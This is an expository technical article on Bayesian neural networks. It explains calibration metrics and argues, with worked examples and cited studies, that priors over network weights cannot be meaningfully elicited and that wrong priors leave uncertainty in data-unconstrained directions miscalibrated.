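# Priors over neural-network weights: why they cannot be elicited, and how wrong priors and likelihoods spoil Bayesian calibration

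## Bayesian inference for neural networks and what calibration means

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. It averages the predictions of many weight settings, and the spread among those predictions measures how much the training data leave undetermined. The method requires a prior, which is the probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data for a given setting of the weights. The resulting uncertainty depends on both, and nobody has a reliable way to say what the prior should be.

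Bayesian neural networks are attractive mainly for practical reasons. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) points to medicine and other safety-critical work, where a system with trustworthy uncertainty estimates could refer doubtful cases to a human expert, and to sciences such as chemistry, where measurements are expensive and researchers want to know which to make next.

### From weights to predictions

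A neural network is a function f(x, θ) of an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and a vector θ of all its weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes this function as a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as max(0, z), to every entry. Conventional training searches for a single θ that gives a small loss, such as the mean squared error, on the training examples.

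Bayes' rule puts an update in place of the search. With D for the training data,

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(D | θ) is the likelihood, and p(θ | D) is the posterior, the distribution over the weights after seeing the data. The denominator p(D) is an integral over all the weights at once, so nobody can compute the posterior of a large network directly. Conventional training with a squared-error loss and a penalty on squared weights finds one set of weights at a peak of the posterior, because, up to constants, the loss is the negative logarithm of a normal likelihood and the penalty is the negative logarithm of a normal prior. The usual default prior is the isotropic Gaussian, in which every weight is independently normal with mean zero and the same variance.

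A forecast of the outcome y′ at a new input x′ comes from the posterior predictive, which averages the network's predictions over the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

In practice, one draws a finite number of weight settings from the posterior and takes the plain average of their predictions (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026, *Position*).

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Let

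f(x, θ) = θ₁ max(0, x) + θ₂ max(0, x − 2),

where only the two output weights are unknown. Each has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals f plus normal noise of variance 1. Suppose the data consist of one observation, y = 1 at x = 1. The second unit is zero there, so the observation bears on θ₁ alone. Its posterior is normal with mean ½ and variance ½, while θ₂ keeps its prior. At x = 1 the posterior predictive has mean ½ and variance ½ + 1 = 1.5. At x = 4 the function is 4θ₁ + 2θ₂, and the posterior predictive has mean 2 and variance 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

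The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) splits predictive variance into the average noise variance, which it calls data uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means, which it calls model uncertainty. In the example, data uncertainty is 1 at both inputs, while model uncertainty rises from ½ to 12 as x moves away from the data. More observations would reduce model uncertainty but leave data uncertainty unchanged. However, 4 of the 12 units come from θ₂, about which the data contain no information. That contribution is determined entirely by the prior, and a prior variance of 100 for θ₂ would have raised it from 4 to 400.

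### Why one setting of the weights is not enough

If θ₁ = 1 in the same example, then θ₂ = 3 and θ₂ = −3 both fit the observation perfectly, but they predict 10 and −2 at x = 4. Real networks can fit their data with a huge range of different weights. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2017 result that a simple two-layer network with more parameters than training examples can reproduce any set of outputs on those examples. Such a network is called overparameterised because it has more weights than the data can determine.

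Retraining the same network can produce models that are about equally accurate but disagree on individual inputs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks for each setting on three tabular and two image datasets. Within a pool they varied either a single source of randomness (the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training) or all of them together. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best and counted the inputs on which at least two of them disagreed. Changing the initial weights often produced the most disagreement, even though it left fewer networks with near-best accuracy. Average accuracy does not reveal this disagreement. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) uses the established term underspecification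 for a training procedure that can yield many predictors that validation data cannot distinguish but that behave differently in deployment. A pool of retrained networks is not a posterior, but it shows how arbitrary the choice of a single network can be.

### Measuring calibration

Averaging over weights is useful only if the resulting probabilities can be taken at face value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example of Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, a diagnostic system is calibrated if, among all patients to whom it assigns a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% have it. For an outcome Y that is 0 or 1 and a stated probability q, the condition is

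E[Y | q] = q for every q that occurs.

The expected calibration error is the average distance between the two sides. The usual estimate sorts forecasts into bins and computes

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |mean forecast − observed frequency|.

Suppose a model makes ten forecasts of 0.9, of which seven come true, and ten of 0.6, of which six come true. The ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. Chatterjee and Barber square the difference between forecast and observed frequency before averaging, which gives 0.02 here.

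Published values of this measure deserve some suspicion. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, so a miscalibrated model can score zero. Sampling noise instead raises the binned estimate, which *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes as biased upward and dependent on the choice of bins. Better binning cannot fully fix this. For models whose forecasts fill some interval around a value c, Chatterjee and Barber show that any estimator's expected value will, for some distribution of the data, differ from the true squared error by at least c(1 − c)/2. This bound is 1/8 for c = ½ and does not shrink as the sample grows. Useful estimates therefore require assumptions, for example that the gap between forecast and frequency varies smoothly with the forecast.

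Calibration is also cheap to achieve. Thirteen of the twenty events above came true, and a forecast of 0.65 for all of them would have had an ECE of zero while telling no case from any other. Proper losses guard against this. A loss is proper if stating the true probability minimises its expected value, and the two common ones are

log loss = −log(probability given to what happened),

Brier score = (q − Y)².

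For the ten forecasts of 0.9, the log loss is 0.105 when the event happens and 2.303 when it does not, for an average of 0.76. Forecasts of 0.7 would have scored 0.61. The Brier score averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, against 0.21 for forecasts of 0.7. The difference of 0.04 is (0.9 − 0.7)², the squared calibration error of the group. In general, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which measures the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the same decomposition for every proper loss. A model can therefore improve its log loss by separating the cases better, without becoming better calibrated.

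For a numerical outcome y, the log loss uses the forecast's probability density. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss is log σ² + ((y − μ)/σ)², apart from a constant and a factor of ½. When y is 2 away from μ, this expression is 4 if σ = 1 and about 2.4 if σ = 2, so a forecast that understates its uncertainty gets a higher loss.

The other tool for numerical quantities is coverage, the fraction of repeated datasets for which an interval contains its target. If 95% intervals from 200 datasets contain their target 180 times, their coverage is 90% and they are too narrow.

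Whether an interval is calibrated depends on the quantity it is meant to cover. For example, suppose 24 observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and the mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior standard deviation of the mean is 1/√25 = 0.2, so a 95% interval for the mean extends 0.39 either side of the centre. A new observation also includes noise, so its standard deviation is √(1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.02 and its 95% interval extends 2.00 either side. The narrower interval is valid for the mean but contains a new observation only about 30% of the time. With more data, the interval for the mean shrinks towards a point, but the interval for a new observation never becomes narrower than the noise alone would make it. In a neural network, different weight vectors can compute the same function, so a single weight rarely has a true value worth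 covering. The targets of interest are the function value f(x) and the new observation y′.

### Why exact Bayes is calibrated on average

Suppose that θ really is a draw from the prior p(θ), and that the data are then a draw from the likelihood p(D | θ). For every dataset D, let C(D) be a region that holds 95% of the posterior. The chance that it contains θ, over repeated draws of both θ and D, is

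Pr(θ ∈ C(D)) = ∫∫ 1[θ ∈ C(D)] p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ dD

= ∫ { ∫ 1[θ ∈ C(D)] p(θ | D) dθ } p(D) dD

= ∫ 0.95 p(D) dD = 0.95,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The second line uses nothing except Bayes' rule, in the form p(D | θ) p(θ) = p(θ | D) p(D). Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, give the same proof in more general terms. It carries over to forecasts: if y′ comes from the same θ, then p(y′ | x′, D) is its true distribution given the data, so events with a stated probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The result holds for any sample size and any number of weights.

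The guarantee holds on average over the prior, so coverage can vary widely between individual parameter values. With one observation y from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the same standard normal prior for θ, the 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.39. This interval covers θ 99.4% of the time if θ is 0, but only 41% of the time if θ is 3. The average is still 95% because values like 3 are rare under the prior. Liu and colleagues argue that analysts who use a prior for convenience should require the stated coverage at every fixed θ, which implies the right average whatever distribution θ came from.

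The derivation uses three assumptions: the prior is right, the likelihood is right, and the computation of the posterior is exact.

A failure of either of the first two is misspecification. A likelihood is misspecified when no parameter value makes it equal to the process that produced the data. For example, a normal model with variance fixed at 1 is misspecified for data whose variance is 4, because only its mean can be adjusted. A prior is misspecified when it does not express the available knowledge. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes the ideal prior as a density that exactly encodes the user's beliefs, and considers it unattainable in practice. The calibration argument requires more, because sincere beliefs can be wrong. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) stresses that this kind of calibration arises only when the prior corresponds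 to the process that generates the parameters. This condition is odd for a network, because no natural process draws its weights from a distribution. The nearest sensible reading is that the functions the prior makes probable should resemble those the network will have to learn.

The third assumption can fail while the other two hold. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (Lee, Nicholls and Ryder, 2018) studies this case, in which the user has the ideal prior and likelihood but only an approximate posterior. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) created an example in a one-parameter normal model by shrinking the posterior standard deviation to a third of its correct value. A nominal 95% interval then covers the parameter about 49% of the time. They drew parameters from the prior and data from the likelihood, checked how often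 the intervals contained the parameter, and searched for the right factor by which to widen them. Widening by the factor they found, 3.10, restored coverage to 95.2%. This kind of check tests only the computation, because the simulated data are drawn from the model itself.

### Methods of approximation

Four methods account for most of the experimental evidence on Bayesian networks.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights like a particle rolling over a landscape, guided by the gradient of the log-posterior, and collects settings whose long-run distribution is the posterior.
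- Variational inference picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior, and in its mean-field form that family treats all weights as independent.
- The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way and then places a normal distribution around the result, with a width set by the curvature of the loss.
- Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions, which amounts to a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

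Sampling used to be the more accurate option but took too much computation to be practical, and the gap in computation between it and other methods has narrowed. Sommer and Rügamer report that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. Their examples include image classifiers with 11 million to 73 million weights and the fine-tuning of 218 million weights in a language model with 8 billion.

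### Temperature and learning rate

Many researchers depart from Bayes' rule on purpose, by making the posterior sharper or flatter than the rule prescribes. They do this in two ways that are easy to confuse. The temperature T acts on the whole posterior, prior included:

p(θ | D)^(1/T) ∝ p(D | θ)^(1/T) p(θ)^(1/T).

T = 1 is Bayes' rule, and T below 1 gives a sharper, "cold" posterior, which in some experiments predicts better. The learning rate w, which has nothing to do with an optimiser's step size, multiplies the log-likelihood and leaves the prior as it was:

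p(D | θ)^w p(θ).

For four observations with average 1, noise variance 1 and a standard normal prior on the mean, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. Setting the temperature T to ½ halves the variance to 0.1 and keeps the mean at 0.8. Setting the learning rate w to 2 instead gives a variance of 0.11 and moves the mean to 0.89, closer to the data, because each observation now counts twice while the prior is unchanged. With a normal prior centred on zero, temperature T has the same effect as learning rate w = 1/T combined with a prior variance multiplied by T, so lowering T also tightens the prior. The literature does not use the names of the two methods consistently, and Jewson lists "tempered", "fractional" and "power" posterior as names for the version with w.

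## Why nobody can state a meaningful prior over weights

Exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only if the prior is right, and a prior normally comes from what somebody already knows. Elicitation turns that knowledge into a probability distribution by asking people for judgements they can make. It works tolerably well for quantities people understand, but it fails for the weights of a neural network, mainly because nobody knows anything about an individual weight.

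### Elicitation where it works

Suppose a statistician asks a doctor how much a new drug lowers blood pressure in the average patient. The doctor's best guess is 8 units, and the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the true figure lies between 5 and 11. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean, so the statistician fits a normal prior with mean 8 and standard deviation 3/0.674 ≈ 4.45.

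The statistician then works out what else this prior implies and takes the results back to the doctor. The prior gives a 3.6% chance that the drug raises the average patient's blood pressure. If individual responses vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10, one patient's response has a standard deviation of √(4.45² + 10²) ≈ 10.9, and the chance that this patient's pressure rises is about 23%. The doctor can judge from experience with patients whether that figure is plausible. If it is not, they revise the prior and check again.

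Even in this easy case, many different priors fit the doctor's answers. A Cauchy distribution can have the same median and quartiles as the normal prior, but its much heavier tails give an 11% chance that the drug raises the average pressure, three times the normal prior's figure. Further questions would rule out some of these priors but never leave only one. Jewson notes that people can accurately give broad structural judgements and a few probability statements, but specifying a prior density requires infinitely many such statements, and nobody can elicit them all in the time a real problem allows. Analysts therefore work with an approximate prior, and the analysis is meaningful only if the resulting posterior is close to the one the ideal prior would have produced.

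In traditional statistics, practitioners manage this risk by checking whether the prior or the likelihood is badly wrong, choosing a better one if so, and repeating until both seem close enough (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019, *Generalized Variational Inference*). This routine suits models with a few interpretable parameters, where domain experts can contribute and the search for a good model is often instructive in itself.

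### What a single weight means

The small network of the previous section had a weight θ₂ that multiplied max(0, x − 2). That weight has a clear meaning: it is the change in the function's slope at x = 2. If x were the dose of a drug, a doctor might well have an opinion about it. However, the weight has this meaning only because the example fixed everything else about the unit in advance. In a real network, a hidden unit contributes

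v max(0, ux + b),

and u, b and v are all unknown. For positive u, the slope changes at x = −b/u, and it changes by uv. The output weight v alone determines neither the place nor the size of the change. A question about v has no answer until somebody specifies u and b, and in a deeper network also the weights of every layer before and after.

Arbel and colleagues observe that researchers usually don't know what each unit represents, so they cannot easily translate what they know into a prior over weights. Their examples of such knowledge, that only a few input features matter or that the signal is weak relative to the noise, describe the whole function rather than individual weights.

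Symmetries make the problem worse. Take a layer of H units that use the tanh function, with output

f(x) = Σ v_h tanh(u_h x + b_h).

Swapping two units, together with their weights, leaves the sum unchanged, and the H units can be arranged in H! orders. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of u_h, b_h and v_h together also leaves the sum unchanged, and the signs can be reversed independently for each unit. Every function therefore has at least 2^H × H! equivalent weight settings. For H = 10 this is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion. For two such layers in sequence, the number of equivalent settings is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

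Knowledge about the function gives no reason to prefer one of these settings to another. If the prior treats them all alike, every output weight has the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero. A respondent asked for the median of any weight would then answer zero, whatever they know about the problem. In the blood pressure example, the median was the most informative thing the doctor could provide. Asking a language model instead of the doctor would not help, because the difficulty is in the question.

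The ReLU function, max(0, z), has another symmetry. For any positive c,

v max(0, ux + b) = (v/c) max(0, cux + cb),

so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weight by c without changing the function. The prior density does change. With b = 0 and independent standard normal priors on u and v, the density is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2). The settings u = v = 1 and u = 4, v = ¼ compute the same function, but the density at the second is about 1,100 times lower. No belief about the function could justify that ratio.

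Bayesian inference handles this consistently, because it adds up the probability of all the settings that compute a function. But the density at a single setting expresses nothing that a person could check, and the belief that matters results from combining weights. If u and v are independent standard normals, their product, which is the change in slope, has mean 0 and variance 1. It lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 22%, against 8% for a normal variable of the same variance, and beyond ±3 with probability 2%, against 0.3%. Two ordinary priors on weights therefore imply a fairly specific prior on slopes, which makes both negligible and very large changes more likely than a normal prior would.

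### Width and the number of weights

A prior on one weight also means different things in networks of different sizes. Take a network with one layer of H ReLU units, and suppose that at some input x the quantity inside each unit is a standard normal variable under the prior. The mean square of each unit's output is then ½. If the output weights are independent with variance 1,

Var f(x) = H × 1 × ½ = H/2.

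With the same prior on each weight, the standard deviation of the function grows as the square root of the width, from 5 with 50 units to 50 with 5,000 units. For an outcome that rarely leaves the range from −3 to 3, the resulting prior over functions is too loose at 50 units and absurdly so at 5,000.

Radford Neal's solution in the 1990s was to give each output weight a variance of ω²/H, where H is the number of hidden units. The function's variance is then ω²/2 at every width. With ω² = 2, the function has standard deviation 1 whether the network has 50 hidden units and output weights of typical size 0.2, or 5,000 hidden units and output weights of typical size 0.02. Neal also showed that, as H grows, the function becomes a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin,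 2021) notes that this limit holds for any independent prior with finite variance. It follows from the central limit theorem, and the limit depends on the output weights' prior only through its variance. Even if an expert could specify the shape of that prior, the shape would have no effect on the functions of a very wide network.

The scaling fixes one fault of the default prior by making the prior on each weight depend on how many other weights there are. This confirms that nobody had beliefs about individual weights in the first place. The person must still choose ω, and can do so sensibly only by thinking about the range of f(x).

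The number of weights creates a further difficulty. A standard normal prior looks vague for one weight, since it allows anything from about −2 to 2, but it is extremely specific about the overall size of a million independent weights. The sum of their squares has mean 1,000,000 and variance 2,000,000, so the length of the weight vector is about 1,000 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. With 95% probability, the root-mean-square weight lies between 0.9986 and 1.0014. Nobody has beliefs this precise about a network's weights before seeing any data. Fortuin argues more generally that the standard Gaussian is informative because it concentrates the probability in a thin spherical shell, which rarely reflects useful knowledge and can severely bias the inference.

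### The argument that a principled prior is impossible

Knoblauch and colleagues use several of these difficulties to argue that specifying a weight prior in a principled way is "impossible in practice". They set a demanding standard, under which a principled prior should encode the best available judgement about the parameters, using all the information the modeller has.

Knoblauch and colleagues give two reasons why weight priors cannot meet this standard. The first is that a network is a black box whose weights do not correspond to interpretable quantities, so knowledge about the data provides no basis for beliefs about the weights. The second is that large networks require a lot of computation, which pushes researchers towards priors that factorise, meaning that each weight is independent of the rest. The default is usually a standard normal distribution for every weight, which nobody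 chose as a description of their beliefs. They conclude that such a prior really serves as a regulariser, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

Factorising the prior rules out the dependence between weights that even a simple belief can require. Suppose an expert is confident that a ReLU unit's change in slope, uv, is close to 1, and knows nothing else. The settings that agree with this belief lie near the curve uv = 1, where a small u goes with a large v, so the prior needs strong dependence between the two weights. Independent priors can keep the product near 1 only by also fixing u and v individually, for example both near 1, which the expert has no grounds for doing. Specifying all the dependences is also unrealistic, because a general normal prior on a million weights has about 500 billion distinct variances and covariances. An isotropic Gaussian needs only one number, the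 common variance.

Better computation may remove the second reason, the pressure to factorise, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can handle dependent priors in principle and sampling has become much less computationally demanding. The argument depends mainly on the first reason, the lack of interpretability, because a researcher with unlimited computing power would still not know which dependent prior to write down.

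The argument also applies only to weights. People may still have relevant beliefs that they cannot express as a distribution over weights, which is why much later work states priors on functions instead. The default prior is not necessarily bad either. A distribution that nobody believes could still give sensible functions, and whether it does is an empirical question.

A natural response is to give up on beliefs and use an objective prior, which a formal rule derives from the likelihood. The best-known rule is that of Harold Jeffreys,

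p(θ) ∝ √det I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sharply the distribution of the data depends on each parameter. Fortuin considers objective priors often intractable for deep networks, because they require this matrix, or a series of ever larger integrals, or a division of the parameters into those of interest and those that are merely a nuisance. For a million weights the Fisher matrix has 10¹² entries, and Jeffreys' rule needs its determinant at every setting of the weights.

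Networks with ReLU units have a more basic problem. For the model y = uvx plus noise of variance 1, with positive u and x, the Fisher matrix is the mean of x² times

[ v²  uv ]
[ uv  u² ],

and its determinant is u²v² − (uv)² = 0. The rescaling symmetry means that there is always a direction in which the weights can move without affecting the data, so the determinant is zero everywhere and the rule gives no prior at all.

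A flat prior, with equal density everywhere, fails for a related reason. It is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. In a small model this often does no harm, because the data make the posterior proper. But in the two-unit network of the previous section, the single observation carried no information about θ₂. A flat prior on θ₂ would therefore leave its posterior flat too, and the network could make no forecast at x = 4. An overparameterised network has many directions in weight space that the data do not constrain.

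Knoblauch and colleagues call objective priors a principled and natural response to the criticism of ill-informed priors, but set them aside because most are improper, which makes most of the divergences in their method undefined. Fortuin warns more generally that even the Jeffreys prior can lead a person to accept bets that lose money on average, so a formal rule does not guarantee the coherence that makes Bayesian inference attractive.

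Most researchers default to an isotropic Gaussian prior. Arbel and colleagues find no theoretical evidence that it is better than other choices, and say it is popular because its mathematical properties are well studied.

### What functions the default prior implies

The last step of elicitation, checking what the prior implies, is still possible for a network. In a prior-predictive check, one draws weights from the prior, runs the resulting network on real inputs without training it, and looks at the outputs. This lets people judge the prior by its predictions, since nobody understands the weights themselves.

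Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, applied such a check to ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. They drew weights from a standard normal prior, ran each network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged its predicted class probabilities over all the images. In a typical draw, the network assigned almost every photograph to the same few classes, so its average was concentrated on them. Different draws favoured different classes, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

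The near-uniform average gives each class about a 10% chance before any data arrive, but averaging over draws removes information about how predictions for different images depend on each other. In an extreme version of this prior, each possible function assigns every image to one class with certainty, and all ten classes are equally likely. The forecast for the first image is uniform. After one image labelled "cat", nine of the ten functions are ruled out, and the forecast for every other image is "cat" with probability 1. A sensible prior would also start from 10% for each class but would treat the label of one photograph as weak evidence about an unrelated one.

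Wenzel and colleagues then tested whether better scaling would help. They replaced the standard normal prior on each weight with a normal whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the weight's unit, a rule that Kaiming He and colleagues had devised for initialising networks. This applies Neal's idea layer by layer. A 3-by-3 filter over 16 channels has 144 inputs, so the standard deviation is about 0.12. The biases, the constants added inside each unit, kept their standard normal prior. The predictions remained concentrated on the same classes for all images. The researchers suspected the biases, but reducing the biases' standard deviation to one millionth did not change the result.

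A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the prior can fail in two ways. To create artificial data, Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network with five inputs and three classes from the prior. With a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, nearly all the labels fell into a single class. With 0.05, the labels were more varied but hardly depended on the inputs. The researchers settled on He's rule for the weights and 0.05 for the biases after looking at the functions. Thinking about individual weights would not have suggested that choice.

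They concluded that the standard normal is a poor prior for this network from a subjective Bayesian point of view. The check supports this directly, since no one who has seen the photographs believes that they probably all belong to the same class. The paper investigated the harm to trained networks separately, by changing the temperature.

### The reply: architecture as part of the prior

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accept that a weight prior "in isolation, has no meaning" but still defend vague weight priors. Predictions depend on the distribution over functions, which the weight prior and the architecture determine together. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it tends to respond to an object in the same way wherever the object appears. A vague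 prior on its weights can therefore still give an informative and sensible prior on functions.

Wilson and Izmailov's most striking evidence for this comes from untrained networks. They cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in which a simple classifier working on raw pixels reached 54% accuracy. When the images first passed through a convolutional network with random weights, accuracy rose to 71%. Adding a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a tighter normal prior, gained only another 2%. They also cite a 2018 finding by Ulyanov and colleagues that a randomly initialised convolutional network can remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts without having learned from other photographs. In both cases the useful structure must come from the architecture, because the weights were random.

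Wilson and Izmailov also examined the prior over functions. They drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and recorded its output score for one class on pairs of handwritten digits. Across the draws, the scores for two images of the same digit were more correlated than those for images of different digits, at every prior variance they tried. In another experiment, they estimated the probability that a network's prior assigns to the CIFAR-10 labels. The estimate fell as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. The network can fit random labels perfectly, but its prior assigns higher probability to labels that have some relation to the images.

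Wilson and Izmailov also replied to Wenzel and colleagues. Using a similar network and a normal prior with variance 10, they reproduced the finding that each random function favours a single class, which they attribute to the scale of the outputs. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, but scores of 10, 0 and −10 give the first class more than 99.99%. With a smaller prior standard deviation, such as 0.24, random functions spread their probability over many classes. Wilson and Izmailov add that the data soon correct a wrong scale, and they show how functions drawn from the posterior adapt after 10, 100 and 1,000 images.

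This explanation is only partly convincing. A large scale accounts for extreme confidence about each image, but not for the same class winning on every image. To see the difference, suppose that a random network gives class k on image i the score

a (c_k + r_ik),

where c_k is common to all images, r_ik varies from image to image, and a sets the scale. Let the common parts be 1, 0 and −1, and let the varying parts be no larger than 0.1. If a = 10, the first class gets over 99.9% on every image. If a = 0.1, the three classes get about 37%, 33% and 30% on every image. The second function looks far more reasonable when one averages its class probabilities, but it distinguishes between images no better than the first. Reducing the scale has turned confident indifference to the image into unconfident indifference.

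Adjusting the variances of the layers may not help with this. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by α only multiplies its output by α^L. Wilson and Izmailov themselves warn that in ReLU networks, separate variances for different layers can combine to affect only the scale of the output. Without biases, the architecture therefore fixes the ratio of the common part to the varying part.

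Scale alone also does not easily explain the results with He's rule. The rule gives a filter with 144 inputs a standard deviation of 0.12, already below 0.24, yet Wenzel and colleagues still found concentrated predictions. The two groups used different versions of the network, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the architecture matters in ways that a single variance does not capture.

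The correlations in LeNet-5 are better evidence because they concern how predictions vary between images. But almost any smooth function of the pixels would pass this test, since two images of the same digit usually share more pixels than images of different digits. The ordering could also hold if all the correlations were close to 1 and the network barely distinguished the images. The rise from 54% to 71% is stronger evidence, since it measures what the random network adds to the pixels. It shows that the functions are useful for building a classifier, but not that the prior gives them the right probabilities.

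Calibration depends on those probabilities. In the two-unit network, the architecture determined that the slope could change at x = 2, while the prior variance of θ₂ determined how much uncertainty this added at x = 4. An architecture can therefore be an excellent guide to which functions are plausible while the amount of uncertainty still depends on an arbitrary number. Wilson and Izmailov suggest choosing that number by cross-validation, using the value that predicts best on held-out data, or copying a standard value for the penalty on squared weights. Both are reasonable ways to build a working model, but neither bases the number on what anyone believed before seeing the data.

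Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that no fair-minded researcher entirely believes the prior over parameters, and that the resulting distribution over functions may be hard to interpret. They also think the prior of a typical network likely assigns far too much probability to functions unlike those the network will have to learn, and they recommend adjusting the posterior's temperature to compensate. Neither they nor Knoblauch and colleagues think the default prior represents anyone's beliefs, but the two groups disagree about how much that matters when the architecture is good.

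The reply does identify one way to put human knowledge into a network. People know that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of a few pixels, and a convolutional architecture builds this in without anyone having to specify a weight. This is the kind of broad structural judgement that, according to Jewson, people can make accurately. But an expert who makes a judgement of degree, such as that an outcome could plausibly double outside the range of the training data, cannot express it by choosing an architecture or by setting a variance for each of a million weights.

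## How a wrong prior damages calibration when weights outnumber data

A prior that represents nobody's beliefs would do little harm if the data soon outweighed it, and in many statistical models they do. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

log p(θ) + Σ log p(yᵢ | θ).

The log prior stays the same as data accumulate, while the log-likelihood gains a term with every observation, so the prior's influence shrinks. Liu and colleagues list this among the usual defences of priors chosen for convenience. The formal version is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose centre and width do not depend on the prior, and 95% intervals approach 95% coverage.

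The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows and that the likelihood is correct. Different parameter values must imply different distributions of the data, so that enough data could distinguish them. The prior must also have positive density around the true value, because a value with zero prior density has zero posterior density no matter how much data there is.

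Even when all of these hold, it can take many observations for the prior's influence to become small. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and a true mean of 2, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The truth is then four prior standard deviations from the prior mean. After n observations with average ȳ, the posterior has mean nȳ/(n + 4) and variance 1/(n + 4), as if the analyst had added four observations of zero. On average, the posterior mean falls short of 2 by 8/(n + 4).

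With 5 observations the shortfall is 0.89, but the 95% interval extends only 0.65 either side of its centre, so it covers the true mean about 17% of the time. With 100 observations the shortfall is 0.08, the interval extends 0.19 either side, and coverage is about 88%. Coverage reaches 94% at about 1,000 observations. Forecasts of a new observation are affected much less. Their 95% intervals have 87% coverage with 5 observations, because most of their width comes from the noise, which the model specifies correctly.

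### Directions that the data leave untouched

In an overparameterised network, many settings of the weights imply the same distribution of the training data, which breaks the third condition. The consequences are easiest to derive for a model that is linear in its weights,

y = Φθ + noise,

where each of the n rows of Φ holds the features of one training example and the noise has variance σ². Near any particular setting of its weights, a network is approximately such a model, apart from a known offset, with the gradients of f as the features. If the prior is an isotropic Gaussian with variance α², the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

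−|y − Φθ|² / (2σ²) − |θ|² / (2α²).

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal. Its covariance matrix Σ and mean μ satisfy

Σ⁻¹ = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/α²,  μ = ΣΦᵀy/σ².

Now take a direction v in weight space, of length 1, for which Φv = 0. Moving the weights along v changes none of the predictions on the training data. The first equation gives Σ⁻¹v = v/α², and therefore Σv = α²v. The component of the weights along v then has posterior variance α² and posterior mean

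vᵀμ = α²(Φv)ᵀy/σ² = 0.

Both are the same as under the prior, whatever the values in y. Since Φ has n rows, a model with p weights has at least p − n independent directions of this kind. With a million weights and 50,000 numerical observations, there are at least 950,000.

Directions that the data barely constrain also keep most of their prior variance. If v is an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ with eigenvalue λ, the posterior variance along v is α²/(1 + α²λ/σ²). For α² = σ² = 1 and λ = 0.1, 91% of the prior variance remains. A prior with dependences between weights would let the data shift the untouched directions too, but only through the dependences that the prior assumes.

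A model with two weights shows how the prior can determine the width of an interval regardless of the amount of data. Let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with standard normal priors on both weights and noise of variance 1, and let every training input be (1, 1). Each observation then measures the sum θ₁ + θ₂, whose posterior variance is 2/(2n + 1), or about 0.01 after 100 observations. At the test point (1, −1), the function equals the difference θ₁ − θ₂, which has posterior mean 0 and variance 2 for every n, so its 95% interval is always ±2.77. With a prior variance of 100 for each weight, the interval would always be ±27.7. Both intervals would be the same if the training inputs were other multiples of (1, 1).

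Because this interval never moves, it either always covers a given true difference or never does. For example, it always covers a difference of 1 but never one of 4. Across many problems, coverage is 95% only if the true differences have the same spread as under the prior. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, coverage falls to 49%, and more data along (1, 1) cannot raise it.

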